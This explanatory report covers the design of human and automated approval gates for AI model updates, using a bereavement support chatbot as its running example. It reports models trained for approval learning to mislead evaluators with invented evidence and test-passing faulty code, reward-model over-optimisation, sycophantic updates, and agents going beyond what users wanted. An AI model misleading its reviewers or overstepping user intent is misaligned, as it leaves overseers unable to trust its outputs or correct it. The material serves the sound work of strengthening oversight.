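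Cursor's automated tests have a similar gap. *Composer 2.5*, Cursor's announcement of a later model, says that the company trained the model's communication style and that existing benchmarks don't capture this well. A support chatbot on a five-hour cycle would depend on such tests to check its communication style, the quality that matters most to a grieving customer. Feedback would also take much longer than an hour to arrive, because a customer might complain about a cold reply weeks after the funeral, if at all.

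### Corrections to a version already replaced

Late judgements can mislead developers even when they are all right. Suppose the support chatbot's replies to bereaved customers contain no sympathy, and reviewers think two sentences of it would be ideal. Each week the developers correct half of the gap in the latest report. If the reports are current, the number of sentences rises from 0 to 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.9.

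If each report describes the chatbot as it was two weeks earlier, the developers keep adding sympathy after it has enough. The amount of sympathy reaches two sentences in the second week and 3.5 in the fourth, then falls below one by the tenth. Correcting only a seventh of the gap each week would prevent the overshoot, but the chatbot would then take ten weeks to come within a tenth of the target, compared with four when the reports are current.

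Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) studied a simpler version of this problem in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, where programs repeatedly choose among several options and receive the results late. The usual measure is regret, the total loss compared with choosing the best single option every time. Delay adds to the regret when each option's results vary randomly around a fixed average, but multiplies it when the results can change arbitrarily.

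*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) summarises newer and tighter bounds. Leaving out constant factors, they are:

extra regret with fixed averages = number of options × largest number of results outstanding at once

extra regret with arbitrary changes = √(sum of all delays)

With two options and a delay of 100 rounds, the delay adds about 200 to the total regret if each option's average stays fixed, however long the program runs. If the options can change arbitrarily, the delay adds about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and 2,000 after 40,000.

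A company choosing between two finished versions of a chatbot is close to the case with fixed averages, since neither version changes and customers' needs change slowly. Late verdicts then cause a limited, one-time loss. The theory doesn't cover a model that keeps training, because late verdicts are then about a version that no longer exists.

### Training beyond the replies that people judged

A reward model can make old judgements misleading on a larger scale, because it is trained on judgements of one version's replies and then scores replies from later versions, which may look quite different. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then trained a language model to score well with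 a small reward model and used the large one to check the result.

The large model's score, which stood for the truth, rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed the formula

true score = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's replies have changed since training began. According to the formula, a model that goes about 2.7 times as far as the best point is no better than when it started.

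Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited judgements of the old version's replies may lead to the wrong reward model for a later version. A reward model simplifies human preferences, and training fits that simplification to the replies people saw. For example, if the old chatbot's condolences run from 10 to 40 words and the longer ones are better, the reward model may learn that length is good. It would then give a high score to a new version's 200-word condolences, and more judgements of the short ones wouldn't correct the error.

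Ackermann and colleagues propose giving more weight to old comparisons whose replies the new version is still likely to write:

weight = (new probability of reply A × new probability of reply B) / (old probability of reply A × old probability of reply B)

If the new version is three times as likely as the old one to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison of A and B gets a weight of 1.5. This weighting improved results on summaries and chatbot replies without any new judgements. It works less well as the versions become more different, because a few comparisons then receive most of the weight.

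Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how far a fixed set of judgements can take a model. The achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm. A developer could then let the KL divergence grow to about twice its old limit, and the best achievable improvement would rise by about 41%. Old judgements are therefore an expensive way to support a long stretch of training. (The experiments, like those of Gao and colleagues, used a large reward model instead of people.)

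Fresh judgements of the current version help more, up to a point. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that dividing training into k rounds, with new feedback before each, would let a model go k times as far and improve k times as much. They warned that this might stop holding after some number of rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tried four rounds with small models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) and found that the gains shrank after the third. The best results came from keeping all earlier judgements and restarting each round from the original model. When a round continued from a badly over-optimised model, the model usually didn't recover. A company that discovers such a fault in its chatbot should go back to an older approved version, because further training on better feedback may not repair the damaged one.

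Over-optimisation isn't inevitable, though. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested an automated judge adjusted so that its stated confidence matched how often answers were correct. Over 100 training steps, the average reward it gave stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the model's true accuracy. The model was small, and the researchers could check the judge because the questions had answer keys. To do the same for condolences, a company would need new human verdicts throughout training.

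### How much training lag a model tolerates

Studies disagree about how much training lag matters. *GAC* (2026) reports that a standard training method did steadily worse on reasoning problems as its data got older, and collapsed when the data lagged 32 updates behind. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that the same method was almost unaffected at a setting of 64 updates and declined only at 128. The settings may not be comparable, because the system in the second experiment collected new data every 64 updates, so the data was only about 32 updates old on average. Both papers present modified methods that remained stable at every lag tested, so engineers can probably solve much of this problem where a program scores the answers.

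Using a panel of people makes the delay longer. If the panel took two weeks to judge a checkpoint, a developer working at Cursor's pace would have produced 67 newer ones by then.

A company could discard feedback that arrives too late, but this could bias training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes the trade-off in systems where one group of machines generates answers while another trains on them. A strict age limit keeps the data fresh but makes machines wait for each other, and filtering out late answers can bias training towards shorter, easier examples. A similar bias could affect the support chatbot. A customer with a billing question may rate the reply within a minute, while a widow may write to complain a month later. If the company discarded feedback that arrived more than a week after the conversation, it would lose the widow's complaint but keep the billing customer's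 rating.

### The queue for a decision

A checkpoint every five hours produces about 34 candidates a week. If a panel can review ten a week, the queue grows by 24 each week. After four weeks, 96 candidates would be waiting. The panel would finish reviewing the newest of them almost ten weeks later, after more than 300 others had joined the queue.

Queues become long well before arrivals exceed capacity. If candidates arrive at random, reviews vary randomly in length (following an exponential distribution) and the panel takes candidates in order, then

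mean weeks to a decision = 1 / (reviews possible per week − candidates per week)

The table shows how this applies to a panel that can complete ten reviews a week. Its last column shows the result if every review takes the same amount of time.

| Candidates per week | Mean time to decision, varying reviews | Mean time to decision, equal reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 days | 1.2 days |
| 8 | 3.5 days | 2.1 days |
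| 9 | 7 days | 3.9 days |
| 9.5 | 14 days | 7.4 days |

Going from 8 candidates a week to 9.5 raises the panel's workload by less than a fifth but quadruples the mean time to a decision. At 9.5 the panel has almost no spare time, so it needs weeks to recover from a busy spell. At 8, reviewers are idle for a fifth of the week, which keeps decisions quick, though a manager may see it as a sign that the panel is too large.

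The support chatbot produces only one candidate a week, so there would be no queue if the panel reviewed nothing else. However, experts in communication or counselling are scarce, and a company may ask the same few people to review several products and every prompt change.

### Code review under a flood of AI-written changes

When a queue gets too long, reviewers may shorten it by reading less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI tools. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

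The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

The delays were easy to miss in the company's overall figures. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a commented review took at least 63 hours from start to finish. This rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Across all pull requests, the same measure peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, because more and more changes skipped careful human review.

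Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly, although He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects. The study also covers a single company. Code is a favourable case because automated tests catch some mistakes and others tend to show up when the software breaks, but no failed test or crash would reveal that reviewers of condolences had begun approving them without reading them.

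*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source AI research projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For accounts that submit very large numbers of pull requests, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30% later. A company should therefore record how many replies its reviewers read, since a short queue may mean that they have stopped reading.

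### Freezing and batching candidates

A company can freeze the candidate by setting aside an exact copy for review while training continues on another. Even a late verdict then applies to the version that users will get, but an approved version may be well behind the newest one. Because the reviewers' comments are about the frozen copy, developers should check that a fault still exists in the current version before they train against it.

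Unlike freezing, batching shortens the queue. Each of Cursor's checkpoints builds on the one before, so a panel has no reason to review them all. Whenever it finishes a review, it can take the newest checkpoint and skip the rest. A panel with a capacity of ten would review about three checkpoints in ten and reach each decision in about 17 hours, with no queue.

Batching means that each review covers more changes. If every checkpoint had a 1% chance of introducing a fault, a week's batch of 34 would have a 29% chance of containing at least one. When reviewers reject a batch, developers can look for the source by testing the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the fault, and so on. This takes up to six more reviews. Small batches are easier to repair, and if a company rejects most of its batches, they are too large.

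### A fast loop inside a slow gate

Software can also release small updates automatically between human reviews. For example, reviewers might approve a version of the support chatbot every Monday. During the week, the software would release any checkpoint that passed the tests and stayed within a set KL divergence of the approved version. The research on over-optimisation supports such a limit, because old judgements become less reliable as the model's replies become less like the ones people judged.

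However, distance is an imperfect guide to harm. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. An average over all conversations would hide such a change in the support chatbot. People in distress account for 0.5% of conversations, so if the KL divergence were 10 for replies to them and zero for all others, the average would be only 0.05. The company would have to measure the distance separately for replies to people in distress.

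A safer design sends conversations that show signs of distress to the last version people approved, and uses the fast loop for the rest. If a program recognises 900 of the 1,000 distress conversations each week, a harmful checkpoint would reach only the other 100 and cause about 6 extra bad replies a week instead of 60. Customers in the 900 recognised conversations would get improvements later than everyone else.

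### Limited release while reviewers read

A company can give a waiting candidate to a small share of users, who get its benefits early while reviewers read real conversations. How large the share can be depends on the length of the wait:

largest share of users = acceptable extra bad replies / (extra bad replies per week at full release × weeks until a decision)

The support chatbot's trial is limited to ten extra bad replies, and a harmful update would cause 60 a week if all users had it. The trial could therefore include a third of users if the decision took half a week, but only 8% if it took two weeks. Either trial would include about 167 conversations with people in distress, nearly as many as the 200 replies in a normal review.

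Late approval works only if the company can withdraw the update quickly. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* recommends rolling back automatically when quality falls below a threshold and testing the rollback procedure every quarter. The advice about testing is sound, since OpenAI needed about a day to roll back GPT-4o after deciding to do it. An automatic trigger is less useful here, because no automatic measure reliably detects when a grieving user felt dismissed. The reviewers' count of bad replies would have to be the trigger.

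### When time runs out

Waiting also does harm if the update is good. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of being harmful, and would otherwise lower the chatbot's rate of bad replies to people in distress from 4% to 3%. Each week of waiting then allows an average of nine bad replies that the update would have prevented (0.9 × 10), while each week of running it unreviewed adds an average of six (0.1 × 60). A one-week wait, even for a perfect review, is therefore worthwhile only if the company would otherwise take more than a week and a half to notice the harm and withdraw the update. Many good updates don't help people in distress, so delaying them does those people no harm, though other customers lose some benefit. These figures don't include the financial cost of delay.

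Somebody must decide in advance what happens to a candidate update that nobody reviews in time. AWS warns that people may bypass or drop a change that waits for days on an absent approver. It suggests approving low-risk changes automatically when the deadline passes and sending riskier ones to a backup approver. But under AWS's scheme, low-risk changes need only automated tests, so they should never be waiting for a person.

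Automatic approval is dangerous for any update that needs human review, because it lets more updates through unreviewed when reviewers are busiest. Suppose that updates go live after a week without a verdict, and that reviewers still get to them later. If reviewers can handle ten updates a week and developers submit eight, about 14% would reach users before anyone had reviewed them. If developers submit 9.5 a week, 61% would. Developers could also get a doubtful update released by submitting it during a busy week.

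Automatic rejection keeps unreviewed updates away from users, but it also lets a slow panel block updates unintentionally and encourages developers to look for ways around the approval step. For the support chatbot, the better rule is to keep the old version running, pass the candidate to a second reviewer after a few days, and replace that candidate if a newer one becomes ready. The company should record expired candidates separately from rejected ones, so that a shortage of reviewers isn't mistaken for a run of bad updates.

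## How often reviewers catch what is wrong

The calculations for the support chatbot were based on the assumption that a reviewer flags 70% of bad replies. A company can't check that figure from past verdicts, because a bad reply that the reviewer missed is recorded the same way as a good one. Researchers instead plant faults and measure how often people catch them. The catch rates are often far below 70%.

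### One dangerous command among routine requests

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how carefully people read these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one routine request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

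The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that judges actions before they run, blocked 937 of them (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the automated check alone.

The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had reached 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed the commands, because about 83% approved the command even early on.

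In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's requests for single permissions but 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. That may be true, but the rate can't show it, since a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The rejection rate for plans is ambiguous too, since someone may reject a plan to get a different design without having noticed any danger. The planted command is better evidence because the researchers knew the right answer.

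Anthropic was testing its own product to justify making it the default, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But a language model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what.

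The automated check also does less well on cases that depend on judgement. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the long-run rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

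The 13.6% can't be used to estimate how often someone reviewing condolence messages would catch an unkind one, because whether a reply is unkind may not have a definite answer, unlike whether a command destroys data. It does show how badly people can do when their other work is interrupted by a long series of mostly harmless items to approve.

### Doctors who review AI drafts

Checking an AI-written message to a patient is much closer to checking a support chatbot's replies. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues simulated this task with 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites. Each physician received 18 patient messages with draft replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one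 got the name of a medicine wrong, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. On average, physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% sent it without any edits. At least a fifth therefore edited each draft but left the error in, so an edit was not proof of careful reading.

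The ketoacidosis draft is especially relevant to condolences because its main fault was an omission. It gave generic advice about stomach viruses. To catch the fault, a reader had to think of the missing diagnosis, and only five physicians did. A cold reply to a mourner can have the same kind of fault if it explains the refund correctly but doesn't mention the death.

Twenty physicians is a small sample. For an error that 13 of them missed, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 43% to 82%. Some misses may also reflect gaps in knowledge, since a doctor who didn't know the current vaccination guidance would have given the same advice without a draft. The physicians also had no real patients waiting for an answer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots almost always had to edit the drafts before sending them.

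After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% called them empathetic. Biro and colleagues suggested that this trust was part of the problem. Most of the drafts were fine, and people watch a system less closely the more reliable it seems. If that is right, reviewers will miss a larger share of a chatbot's remaining faults as it improves.

Wrong suggestions from software can also mislead reviewers. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*,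 a review of AI in diagnosis, cautions that the suggestions were simulated and were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level of experience follow wrong suggestions, but it does not measure how often this happens in hospitals.

AI prompts can also make people more likely to miss the errors that the AI misses. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study had only ten readers, and its test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors. Still, a company that shows its reviewers an automated judge's marks should expect them to look less closely at the unmarked replies.

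Warning reviewers about this may not be enough. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions in three of the six cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

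### How training on approval weakens approval

A reviewer at an approval gate has no other task to do at the same time, which should help them catch errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited 45 people whose only task was to judge a model's answers, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The participants caught between 53% and 70% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained for human approval, and between 30% and 52% afterwards.

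Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward designed to match people's judgements. If people can't distinguish a wrong but convincing answer from a right one, both earn the same score, so training doesn't favour the right one. Learning to argue convincingly may also be easier than learning to solve the problem, so the model can end up misleading people without any intention to deceive.

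Wen and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to read and test it. Rewards for question answering came either from earlier human verdicts on such arguments or from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two replies. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks people wrote themselves.

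| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier human verdicts | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers became barely more accurate. With two answers to choose from, random guessing would be wrong half the time. The evaluators' error rate was 58.5%, so they would have done better to ignore the trained model's arguments.

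The result came from changes in the model's answers, not from evaluators making less effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read, yet they passed the tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved and misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward, not training as such.

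These 2024 results come from small models (seven billion parameters) and short time limits. A stronger model might gain more by solving the problem and rely less on persuasion, or it might be more persuasive. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 is consistent with the concern, since users liked a version that served them badly.

The danger for a gate is that reviewers get worse at catching bad replies just when the company changes the version they are judging. Suppose the support chatbot's reviewer still flags 10% of good replies, but a harmful update trained on approval lowers the share of bad replies the reviewer catches from 70% to 41%, the same proportional drop as in the first row of the table. In a sample of 200, the reviewer would flag about 26 of the update's replies, compared with 25 for a version no worse than the current one. With the limit of 33 flags, the review would catch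 about 10% of such updates instead of 45%.

Mixing in replies from the current version wouldn't reveal this, because the reviewer still judges those as well as before. The company can reduce the risk by keeping the gate's verdicts out of the training data and by using different people for the two jobs. But different people may share the same weaknesses, and a polished tone could win over both groups. Wen and colleagues could reward true correctness because their tasks had answer keys. Condolences have no answer key, so the nearest substitute is a slower and better-informed judgement, for example from several experts with no time limit or from people who have recently been bereaved.

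### Checks on the reviewers' attention

A company can run its own version of these experiments by planting bad replies in every review. For the support chatbot, a senior panel could write or collect 20 replies that all its members consider bad, and software could scatter them among the 200 real ones. The reviewers would know that some replies are planted, but not which. The company would remove the planted replies before counting the verdicts.

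Twenty planted replies are too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely in one review. If the reviewer catches 14 of them, the measured rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 85%. If the reviewer catches 140 of 200 over ten reviews, the interval narrows to 63% to 76%. The company should also plant some replies that everyone on the panel considers good, to measure how often reviewers flag good replies by mistake.

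With both error rates known, the company can correct the reviewer's count:

estimated bad-reply rate = (share of replies flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

If the reviewer flags 32 of 200 replies (16%), the estimate is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 10%. The correction removes the bias from the reviewer's errors but not the sampling noise, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 18.5% even if the error rates are known exactly. The correction also fails if the planted replies are easier to spot than the real bad ones. In the example of the update trained on approval, the reviewer would still catch 70% of the old planted replies but only 41% of the update's own bad replies. The formula would then give a bad-reply rate of about 5% for the harmful update, half the real rate. The panel should therefore choose its planted faults from the candidate update's own replies,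 and write new ones for each update only if it can't find enough.

Even then, faults that a whole panel agrees on are probably the more obvious ones, so the measured catch rate is best treated as an upper limit for subtle faults. It doesn't cover replies on which experts disagree in principle.

Blind second review gives an estimate without any planting. A colleague reads the same replies without seeing the original verdicts, and a senior reviewer removes the false flags from both lists. If the two reviewers miss faults independently, then

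estimated number of bad replies = found by reviewer A × found by reviewer B / found by both

Suppose two reviewers check the same replies, each finds 14 bad ones, and 10 of these appear on both lists. The estimated total number of bad replies is 14 × 14 / 10, or about 20. The two lists together contain 18 different replies, so both reviewers missed about two. If the reviewers tend to miss the same replies, the estimate will be too low. If they find the same 14, the estimate is also 14, however many they both missed.

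The second reviewer has to judge each reply without seeing the first reviewer's decision, because people follow wrong advice from other people as well as from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved a reply will tend to approve it too.

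The time a reviewer spends on each reply is easy to record and can reveal neglect, since nobody can read a 300-word exchange with a mourner in five seconds and judge it properly. A normal time is much weaker evidence of good judgement. Wen and colleagues' evaluators worked slightly longer and made more mistakes. Reviewers who learn that a manager is tracking their times may also leave replies open while they do something else.

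The approval rate by position in the session can show whether a reviewer's attention is fading, if software shuffles the replies so that bad ones are equally likely at the start and the end. Real replies give only a weak signal. If a reviewer's catch rate on a harmful update fell from 70% to 21%, as steeply as the testers' rate did in Anthropic's experiment, the number of flags would drop only from eight in the first 50 replies to between five and six in the last 50, a difference chance could easily produce. Planted faults show the change far more clearly. With five planted in each quarter of each session, the same reviewer would catch about 35 of 50 in the first quarter and about 10 of 50 in the last over ten reviews.

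Sánchez proposes similar monitoring for doctors, including how often they override an AI system and how well they perform without it, but says researchers still have to validate these proposals.

### Fewer decisions, rotation and judging first

Anthropic's figures show that people reject plans 13 times as often as single permissions, which suggests that they engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. This is weak evidence that they catch more faults, because plans and permissions can be wrong in different ways, and nobody planted bad plans to see how many of them users would reject. A reviewer at an approval gate already makes one large decision, but it depends on 200 small ones, and the reviewer may tire of those as the testers did.

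The company could shorten the sittings by dividing the 200 replies into four sittings of 50, or by giving 50 to each of four reviewers. The second arrangement is quicker, but the reviewers would still need to read some of the same replies. If repetition caused the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, sittings of 50 may still be too long. However, the testers were approving commands during other work, so their results don't show how long a sitting should be for a panel that reads condolences.

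Rotation could mean moving reviewers to a different task during the day or replacing them every few months. A change of task is easy to arrange and may interrupt the habit of approving. Replacing people is riskier because it removes the panel's shared standard. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists also resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, so a panel of newcomers might miss more errors even if it is fresher.

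The company can test such changes on its own reviewers. It could have them switch tasks after every 50 replies in a randomly chosen half of the sittings, then compare the share of planted faults they catch in each half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 70%, it would need about 93 replies with planted faults in each half, assuming the results are independent. With 20 such replies in each weekly review, the test would take a little over nine weeks.

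Having reviewers record a verdict before they see the AI's suggestion addresses the problem more directly, because they can't have copied that verdict from the AI. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses before they consult the system, though this comes from a conceptual framework, not a trial. The evidence for it is indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy below what participants achieved without recommendations, while correct ones raised it greatly. Hiding the suggestion permanently would therefore also deprive reviewers of useful information.

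The support chatbot's reviewers could record a verdict before seeing the automated judge's opinion, then decide whether to change it. The company should keep both the original and final verdicts. If reviewers often drop correct objections after seeing that the judge passed a reply, the company should count their original verdicts and send the replies on which they disagreed with the judge to someone else.

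This arrangement may also protect skill. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who looked for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. When they worked without AI, the share of procedures in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before their clinics introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. Changes in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall, so the study is only early evidence that reviewers who depend on an automated judge every day could lose skill.

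Even when an AI writes the reply, the reviewer can still do some thinking before reading it. Software could first show only the customer's message and ask the reviewer to name one or two things a good answer must contain, such as an acknowledgement of the death and the correct refund procedure. This is meant to help reviewers notice omissions like the missed ketoacidosis, which are easy to overlook in fluent text. At 30 seconds per message, it would add 100 minutes to a review of 200 replies, so the company should try it on part of the sample and check whether reviewers catch more planted omissions there.

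## Dividing the work between automated judges and people

Reviewers are slow and miss faults, so a company will want to give part of the reading to an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs against written criteria. A judge can score thousands of replies in the time a panel takes to score 200. But its scores are useful only if the company knows how they relate to what qualified people would have decided, and that relation is easy to misread. OpenAI's results from October 2025 illustrate this because they include both clinicians' verdicts and automated scores for the same update.

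### OpenAI's clinicians and its automated scores

OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to improve its responses to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the new model with older ones. OpenAI also ran automated evaluations on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three topics. The last column of the table gives the automated scores, converted into the same form as the clinicians' results.

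| Topic | Clinicians: fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o | Automated compliance score, earlier and new GPT-5 | Fall in non-compliant responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 27% → 92% | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% → 97% | 94% |

On every topic, the automated scores improved more than the clinicians' verdicts. The automated scores improved least on self-harm, where the clinicians saw the most progress. This doesn't show that the automated judge was wrong, because the two sets of figures have different baselines, test sets and measures.

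The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated scores compare it with an earlier GPT-5. If, for example, GPT-4o gave 30 undesired responses in 100, the earlier GPT-5 gave 50 and the new model gave 18, the reduction in undesired responses would be 40% relative to GPT-4o and 64% relative to the earlier GPT-5.

OpenAI chose the conversations in its automated tests because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. If it chose them because the earlier GPT-5 in particular had handled them badly, almost any other model would have scored better.

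The clinicians judged whether a response was desirable, while the automated evaluations measured compliance with OpenAI's taxonomies, its detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations. OpenAI also used those guides to teach the model, so part of the rise to 92% may reflect how well the model learned the guides rather than how much better a clinician would find its responses.

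The 39% reduction in undesired responses that clinicians found could mean a fall from 50% to about 30% or from 10% to about 6%, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the rates. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. How far that agreement exceeds chance depends on the share of responses they called undesired, as in the earlier kappa example.

To learn whether the judge could do some of the clinicians' work, OpenAI would have to run it on the same 1,800 responses and count how often its verdict matched theirs.

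### A judge and clinicians on the same conversations

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of comparison for VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Language models played ten invented users, whose risk ranged from none to immediate and who differed in how openly they talked about it. These users held 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

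Six clinicians took part, and three of them rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from. They assessed whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, stayed supportive and kept within the limits of an AI. For each point, they chose "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". The automated judge received the same questions and instructions.

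Agreement among the clinicians, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). Alpha was 0.81 between the GPT-4o judge and the clinicians' majority rating, and between 0.77 and 0.82 for three other judge models. A majority is easier to match than one clinician, so a fairer test treats the judge as an extra member of the panel. With GPT-4o added, the panel's alpha was 0.76, so GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

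These clinicians agreed much more closely than Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists. They all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. They trained on a detailed form and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Many items on the form were concrete, such as whether the chatbot named a crisis service that is open around the clock. Quality also varied widely: 31% of the clinicians' ratings were "best practice" and 24% were "high potential for harm". The high alpha therefore shows how closely clinicians can agree when they have a settled standard and clear questions, though some of the agreement may come from a shared company culture. Bentley and colleagues, who also work for Spring Health and own shares in it, call for the study to be repeated with outside clinicians.

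The judge models were weaker on the most serious faults. A majority of the clinicians rated 106 items as having a high potential for harm, and the four models identified between 77% and 85% of them. A judge that misses about a fifth of the dangerous responses is useful for comparing versions but not reliable enough to clear a release on its own.

The study is also little help with condolences, because an automated judge could match these clinicians closely without having to recognise a reply that would hurt a mourner. The most common serious fault, found in 144 of 270 ratings, was that the chatbot had not asked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, which is easy to check. The clinicians found a high potential for harm in only 2 of 270 ratings of supportiveness, one for a judgemental remark and one for too much validation. The form counted robotic replies as merely suboptimal.

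### Letting the judge decide only when it is confident

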